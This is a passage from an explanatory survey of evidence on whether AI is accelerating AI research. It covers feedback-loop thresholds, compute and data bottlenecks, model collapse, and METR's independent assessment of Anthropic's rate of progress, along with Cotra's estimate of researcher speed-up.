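They have almost no direct evidence of how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

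Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the documentation of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to meet the condition throughout.

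If each extra ECI point makes research about 9 per cent more productive, each round of feedback is weaker than the last. Suppose a human researcher's idea adds one point. The resulting gain in productivity eventually puts efficiency about 9 per cent above where it would otherwise have been, which is worth another 0.56 points. The next round adds 0.32 points and the one after it 0.18, and the total approaches 2.3. AI therefore more than doubles the value of the original idea, but the feedback does not sustain itself. If each point made research 15 per cent more productive, every round would add a full point.

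The survey answer is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and making engineers faster does not speed up the parts of research that wait for experiments. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the sixteen points, each of those eight would have added almost 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

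The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range widely, and if research effort still triples every year, each implies a different threshold:

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
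| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

The lowest figure is an estimate for small models. The highest comes from a 2026 article by Ho and covers every stage of building a model, whereas the estimate of 3 times covers only the first stage of training. With Ho's figure, the estimate of 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding help grew a hundredfold in six months. Settling the matter would require better data from the companies. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (July 2026) was similarly cautious, concluding that a substantial acceleration was possible but that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress was the most uncertain link.

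The calculation also leaves out money. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model better. This isn't self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, because outside inputs grow, but it still counts in a race. In the extended version of the model, the economic loops add to the core loop, so if the core loop supplies 0.56 of the required total, revenue needs to supply the other 0.44. A company could therefore accelerate for as long as it could buy the chips, even if its AI were not good enough at research to drive the acceleration alone.

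### Fast progress and self-amplification

How fast a company is improving is a poor guide to how close it is to the threshold. Mikhail Burtsev explains why in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a reproduction number much like Yudkowsky's k. If the number is above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows with each cycle of development, and if it is below 1, the gain dies away, like the human researcher's extra point in the 9 per cent example.

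To calculate the reproduction number, Burtsev starts with the potential gain, which is how much more productive research would become if the company could use everything that a better AI produced. Burtsev multiplies this by the share of the gain that survives review, testing and training, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the potential gain is 1.2, half of it survives, and research gets harder at a rate of 0.8, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the company improves its review process so that 80 per cent survives, the number rises to 1.2. The company would then have crossed the threshold without a more capable model and without removing people from the process.

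A company's basic research speed does not affect its reproduction number. Twice as much human effort brings gains twice as fast, but it also uses up the available ideas twice as fast, and the two effects cancel out. A rich company could therefore make rapid progress with a reproduction number of 0.5. A company could also be past the threshold without anyone noticing for a long time. If the number is 1.1, a gain takes six months to feed back into research, and without feedback research would get harder fast enough to wipe out nearly two-thirds of an extra gain in a year, then by Burtsev's formula an extra gain would take about eleven years to double.

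Once a company is past the threshold, more research effort speeds up the amplification, but only up to a limit. An extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If a company has a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, one extra point could become at most 1.5 points after six months and 2.25 after a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

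Rivals can also push each other over the threshold. Suppose that each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own. If an extra point at one company also leads to 0.4 points at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1, and together they sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. A measurement inside one company could miss this. Secrecy might therefore slow the whole industry down, even though each company keeps secrets to get ahead.

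Burtsev does not expect amplification to last forever. As researchers exhaust a particular approach, research gets harder at an increasing rate, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again. A major scientific advance could then open new opportunities and restart amplification.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he argued that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9 per cent estimate implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong.

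Part of Naam's case is how often AI still needs help. OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of its internal research tasks without human intervention when the task would have taken a person less than fifteen minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and did no better in July than in the months before. Based on ECI scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, to succeed at that rate on four-hour tasks, which are 16 times longer. His arithmetic is right, but the comparison is little help in judging the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs help every fifteen minutes can still make a researcher twice as productive.

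Naam gives more direct evidence about the loop in a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He notes that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens went with about 7 per cent more experiments, an elasticity of about 0.1.

Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates implying that one ECI point is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. With an elasticity of 0.1, those extra researchers would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research. The threshold is 15 per cent, so the loop comes out 5 to 10 times too weak, which matches his range.

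The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are doubtful. The number of experiments is a crude measure of research, since an agent can also improve an experiment, analyse it better or show that it isn't worth running. A shortage of chips could also have held the number down, however useful the agents were. The conversion rate between better AI and more AI comes from 2023, and it may not apply to tasks that a weaker model cannot do at all, no matter how many copies work on them. A different source gives a similar answer. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were the gain over the same 16 ECI points, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Most of the disagreement between Naam and Cunningham et al. is therefore about how much AI helps researchers, and engineers' own reports of a fourfold gain are weak evidence for the higher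 figure.

In his follow-up, Naam also questions whether enormous numbers of AI researchers would change this. By his account, Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the best evidence from large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse, where each doubling of the team adds at most the same fixed amount. He argues that such returns cannot sustain the loop if every doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research.

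He is right about the long run, but the long run may be far away. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many agents, which adds 20 per cent of the original research output, but also raises the research needed for the next doubling by 10 per cent. The additions stay the same size while the requirement compounds, so the requirement eventually overtakes output, but not until the fifteenth doubling. Before then, efficiency would have risen more than 16,000-fold, always faster than at the start. With less favourable numbers, the requirement would outgrow output immediately, so a lot depends on how steeply output rises in the early doublings.

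Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are broadly on Naam's side. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This alone does not rule out acceleration, as the chip example shows. On the other side, METR finds that Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and judges that this is mostly because of AI (Hyperdimensional also discusses this finding). The doubling matters to Anthropic's rivals, but on Burtsev's account it could happen whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

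AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar in AI research because, he argues, it too has many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to look for them. If he is right, Naam's figures could go out of date very quickly. But the faster AI made the easy discoveries, the sooner they would run out, and progress would then depend on whether it could make the hard ones.

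## Inputs that could hold the loop back

Hard discoveries take experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour but no extra chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. They might instead use that time to design better experiments, and so need fewer of them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company would raise its ratio of compute to labour to produce the same research at the lowest cost. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

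The table shows what happens to research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed, starting from a point where both matter equally. With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of the product of labour and compute, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output. With an elasticity of zero, the scarcer input determines output and the extra labour adds nothing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
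|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output. This caps the speed of research but not capability, since a company limited to twice its old output still makes discoveries.

Whether the acceleration condition holds also depends on the elasticity. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that existing ideas supply direct feedback of 0.3, and that 1 per cent more research effort speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. If labour and compute are substitutes, the total approaches 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and growth accelerates. At an elasticity of exactly 1, with labour and compute having equal shares, labour's contribution is halved and the total is only 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If labour and compute are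 complements, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, which leaves 0.3.

### What four companies' spending implies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements or salary websites, and compute prices from chip rental prices. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

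Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. But frontier models were also growing, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

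An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 380 times as much of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But if a frontier-sized experiment also needs 380 times as much compute, it costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Companies still run as many of these experiments per employee as before. They have not replaced expensive experiments with people, which implies an elasticity of zero.

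Neither estimate is secure. The number of frontier-sized experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so assuming a constant ratio means assuming that this number never changed. The training figures also appear on both sides of the second regression, which probably helps explain its nearly perfect fit. The ratio itself looks wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. This error matters only if the ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. The estimate for raw compute is fragile too, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, just below the dividing line, though Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout.

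A company might also get around the bottleneck by running smaller experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute they would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu point out that this ability would not change the conditions for an explosion if it stayed fixed, because it would multiply the number of experiments only once. AI that kept getting better at predicting from small runs would keep increasing that number.

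### More tasks, or more work per chip

Besides running experiments, chips run the AI researchers themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) covers only this second use of compute. Tadepalli objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

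His model has two channels, and a company needs both. He defines "capability" as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and "efficiency" as how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and an AI that can do nine-tenths of the research tasks. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, even with unlimited compute. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the limited work on the others. If the AI can instead do nearly every task, but its chips can supply only as much labour as 2,000 people, total research labour cannot exceed the equivalent of 3,000 people. Automating more tasks doesn't raise that limit, because the AI has to spread the same compute over all of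 them.

To find out whether both channels are improving fast enough, Tadepalli estimated six inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 times |
| Growth of research staff per year | 2.4 times | 1.9 to 3.2 times |
| Growth of METR's time horizon per year | 6.9 times | 4.8 to 10.6 times |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46 per cent | 31 to 71 per cent |
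| Share of remaining work automated when the horizon doubles | 60 per cent | 30 to 73 per cent |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Each channel has a return to research, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The efficiency return is 1.07, because efficiency grew slightly faster than the research staff. The capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the weaker channel is firmer, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did so 85 per cent of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

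Leaving out experiments could easily change the result. If experiment compute counts as a research input alongside staff, inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. The capability return looks safer but rests on little data, since only 15 of the tasks behind the 60 per cent figure took people longer than four hours. If that figure were 30 per cent, the capability return would still be about 1.4. The model is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves some work to humans at every level of technology and so cannot describe fully automated research.

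A return below 1 would mean slower percentage growth, but no ceiling. An efficiency return of 1.07 is so close to 1 that we can't reliably tell from Tadepalli's data whether the true return is above or below it.

### Progress that depends on scale

Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth, the lowest of which was only about 1.1 times a year. That estimate, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), covers only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most progress has come from improvements whose effect varies with scale.

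An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Most of the innovations individually made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design called an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including other innovations from the literature still left the total efficiency gain below 100 times.

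Much of the missing progress seems to appear only in larger models. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute companies used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

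This is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest transformer had only 29 million weights and it doesn't cover recent advances in reasoning models. If it is roughly right, the historical growth of efficiency overstates what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, because some of those gains needed ever larger training runs. Smaller experiments would also be less useful than hoped. An innovation that helps only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a company that relied on small tests could discard one as important as the transformer.

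Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms do nothing until the company gets more compute. This would be a plateau rather than a strict ceiling, because 10% more compute would raise the limit by 21%.

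They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide because companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This seems plausible, but nobody can say how much they would find.

Compute might also keep growing, but more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose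 with training compute roughly in line with this relationship, though the increase levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay in reaching an 80 per cent success rate would be longer, at seven years, because more of the progress towards it would fall in the slow period. The dates are outdated, since METR has measured faster growth in recent years, but the comparison still shows how much a slowdown could delay progress. The model leaves out research labour, so it cannot show whether AI researchers would make up for missing chips.

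### Data and the fear of model collapse

Models also need training data. Companies have already used much of the text that people have written, and the obvious replacement is text written by models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on the output of the one before. They reported that rare material disappeared first and that later generations produced increasingly poor text.

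Their main experiment threw away the original data at each step, which no sensible company would do. Keeping just a tenth of it greatly reduced the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared adding to the old data with replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times the original. If each generation's output is added to the earlier data, the original error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65. The early result therefore shows that one careless procedure is dangerous, but it doesn't establish a ceiling for models that train partly on their own output.

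A model can avoid collapse without improving. It gets no new information about the world by learning from its own unfiltered output, but it can get some if something else checks the output. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess entirely from games against itself because the rules determined who had won. Companies can do something similar with computer code, using tests to check it.

Researchers disagree about how important data is overall. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that most of it lets models learn more from the same data. They think better filtering of web text is probably a one-time gain. Practice tasks for later training look more promising, because companies are only beginning to learn how to build them and AI could help. A shortage of data could therefore slow progress in general, but the risk of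 a plateau is greatest for skills that lack a cheap, reliable test.

### Judging the results

A similar difficulty affects research itself. An AI might have an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. If checking the result takes ten minutes, delegating the task takes about four hours of the person's time on average, because they have to do it themselves when the AI fails. If checking takes six hours, the average is ten hours, and doing the task without the AI would be quicker.

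This is one reason a long time horizon at 50 per cent success does not mean that companies can hand over tasks of that length. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, because errors are costly or hard to detect. Tadepalli replies that the success rate does not matter for his purposes, because horizons at 50 and 80 per cent have grown equally fast. That may not hold at 98 per cent. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so his estimate probably applies better to research that is easy to check than to choosing a research direction.

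Bursts of growth are therefore most likely in research that is easy to check. Making a model run faster is easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues expect new network designs to be harder to test, and Gundlach's results suggest that the decisive test may need a very large run. Human judgement would then limit the pace of research that is hard to check. This would slow growth but not stop it, because people would keep making decisions at their own speed, each backed by much more AI work. The limit would also ease if AI learned to check work well. METR found no clear bottleneck in Anthropic's research in 2026.

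A plateau would need a stronger obstacle, such as a kind of work that AI never learns to judge and that becomes too complicated for people to judge. This is hard to rule out, but it would cause a plateau only if companies also could find no indirect test of the work, such as whether a new design eventually produces a better model.

### Chips, power and the money to buy them

The most direct way to overcome a shortage of compute is to buy more. To keep the total computing power of the world's AI chips growing 3.3-fold a year, companies must increase their spending about 2.5-fold a year, because each year's chips deliver only about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the previous year's. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion this year would need to spend about $1 trillion five years from now, and few companies could raise that much unless AI had greatly increased their revenue.

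Power supply and politics could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Such constraints would take effect long before the physical limits of computation. They don't set a ceiling on capability, but slower building would slow its growth. If building stopped altogether, companies could keep using the chips they had, but in the extreme case where better algorithms require greater scale, capability would level off.

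Revenue from better models eases these limits by paying for more chips. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback could drive acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. A point on the ECI takes about 15 per cent more training compute, so for that to happen, each extra point would have to raise the compute budget by more than that. If a company's revenue tripled while its models gained 16 points, each point would have raised revenue by about 7 per cent, roughly half the threshold. Revenue would have to grow about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach it.

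AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. Some of this growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI and would have done so without a better model, which makes the loop look stronger than it is. Investors still provide most of the money that the companies spend. Depending on what they expect, they can pay for chips years before the revenue arrives or cut off funding while models are still improving.

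### Better at AI research, but not at much else

Revenue depends mostly on the broad capability that customers pay for, whereas research could keep accelerating on narrow capability alone.

AI research could accelerate while broad capability levels off. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to narrow capability, but the first doubling adds only 4 points to broad capability, the second adds 2, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Even if each doubling arrived sooner than the last, broad capability would never gain more than 8 points in total. Customers would see little improvement while researchers saw rapid progress. Something like this could happen if models ran out of useful data about messy jobs. Mathematics and parts of chemistry might advance rapidly while law or management barely changed.

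The plateau would eventually affect research too. If customers stopped paying more for each new model, revenue could no longer finance much more compute, and researchers couldn't use any algorithms that worked only at larger scale. A company could rely on investors' money for a while, or switch to research that needed fewer chips.

The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help with the jobs for which data is scarce.

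## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Until late 2026, most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

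### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR's list of the data, reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training over time, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. It did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

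The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gained as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

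METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval, which covers noise in the scores but not the choice of method or the possibility that the index misses something. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Under different analysis choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true figure were 1.4, there would be much less acceleration to attribute to AI.

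The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress then continued at the old pace.

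dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. The exercise is informal and uses a small number of models, but it illustrates a difficulty in measuring the pace of progress. If part of the year's gain came from a single jump, the pace at the end of the year was lower than the year's total suggests.

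The index is also limited because it covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Fast growth in test scores may therefore exaggerate growth in useful ability. But METR also lists signs that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

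### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and presumably kept contributing, but its growth did not speed up. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, though other inputs could have contributed, such as more staff, more chips for experiments or better training data.

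METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. For example, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, before such models were common, so the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low.

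Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and cannot yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. They also described "signs of life" that suggest it could do so soon. This fits METR's earlier objection that research could speed up a great deal before it is fully automated.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The public version also leaves out the analysis, so the finding is not strong evidence against the constraints that economists have modelled.

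Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it considerably shortened a report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose only that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, competition makes the pace of AI development harder to measure.

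Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. Members of METR's team disagreed with one another. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of this shows that METR was wrong, but readers have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust, whereas the figure of 1.9 comes from a stated measurement.

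### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace means going from two units to four. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms have to contribute three, three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute a third of the total, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the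 acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so the speed of research is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the speed of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

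Cotra's last step accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. The number of human researchers still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. After several months at the faster pace, the speed-up must exceed the initial four to nine times. Cotra suggests it may be about ten times, but calls the figure very uncertain.

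Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is better than giving every researcher nine new colleagues, because ten people get in one another's way and have to explain things to one another, so she doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The table repeats the first two steps for different figures, assuming compute previously supplied between a third and a half of progress. The figure of 1.8 means AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling.

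| Acceleration due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of labour, before research gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 4.8 to 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

At the low end of METR's range, AI would have little more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers, which is a large effect for any technology but far less than a tenfold speedup.

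The assumption about how easily labour can substitute for experimental compute matters just as much. If substitution is easier, with an elasticity of 2, Cotra's range of four to nine falls to about three to six. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double the pace of algorithmic improvement, so it could not triple it. AI might also have increased the useful work done by the chips used for experiments, for example by writing more efficient code. If it had doubled that work, a threefold speed-up would take only 4.5 times the labour instead of nine.

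The adjustment for research getting harder is the least certain step. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, that the returns to research are 1, and that the faster pace has lasted six months. If algorithms have improved twice as fast, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Research is harder by the same factor, and making up for this with labour alone takes three times as much labour, so the initial fourfold speed-up becomes twelvefold. If algorithms have improved three times as fast, the initial ninefold speed-up becomes 81-fold. With returns of 2, the two adjusted speed-ups are about 7-fold and 27-fold.

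Cotra notes that her estimate fits surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12. But with reasonable inputs, her derivation can give anything from about 2 to 80, so the match does little to confirm either figure.

### What people say about their own productivity

The figure of twelve comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it was the average for staff using the most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

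It isn't clear what such an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when the reported figure was four, suggests a strict interpretation, in which Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all help from AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time might sincerely report a fourfold gain, even though the task is only part of the job.

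In the best-known experiment on this question, run in early 2025, METR asked sixteen experienced developers to list real tasks on software projects they knew well, then randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

The models in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that, in an attempt to repeat it, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speedup too low, since the people who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and it was hard to measure time on a task for people who ran several agents at once. METR thought that developers were probably faster with AI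 than a year earlier, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

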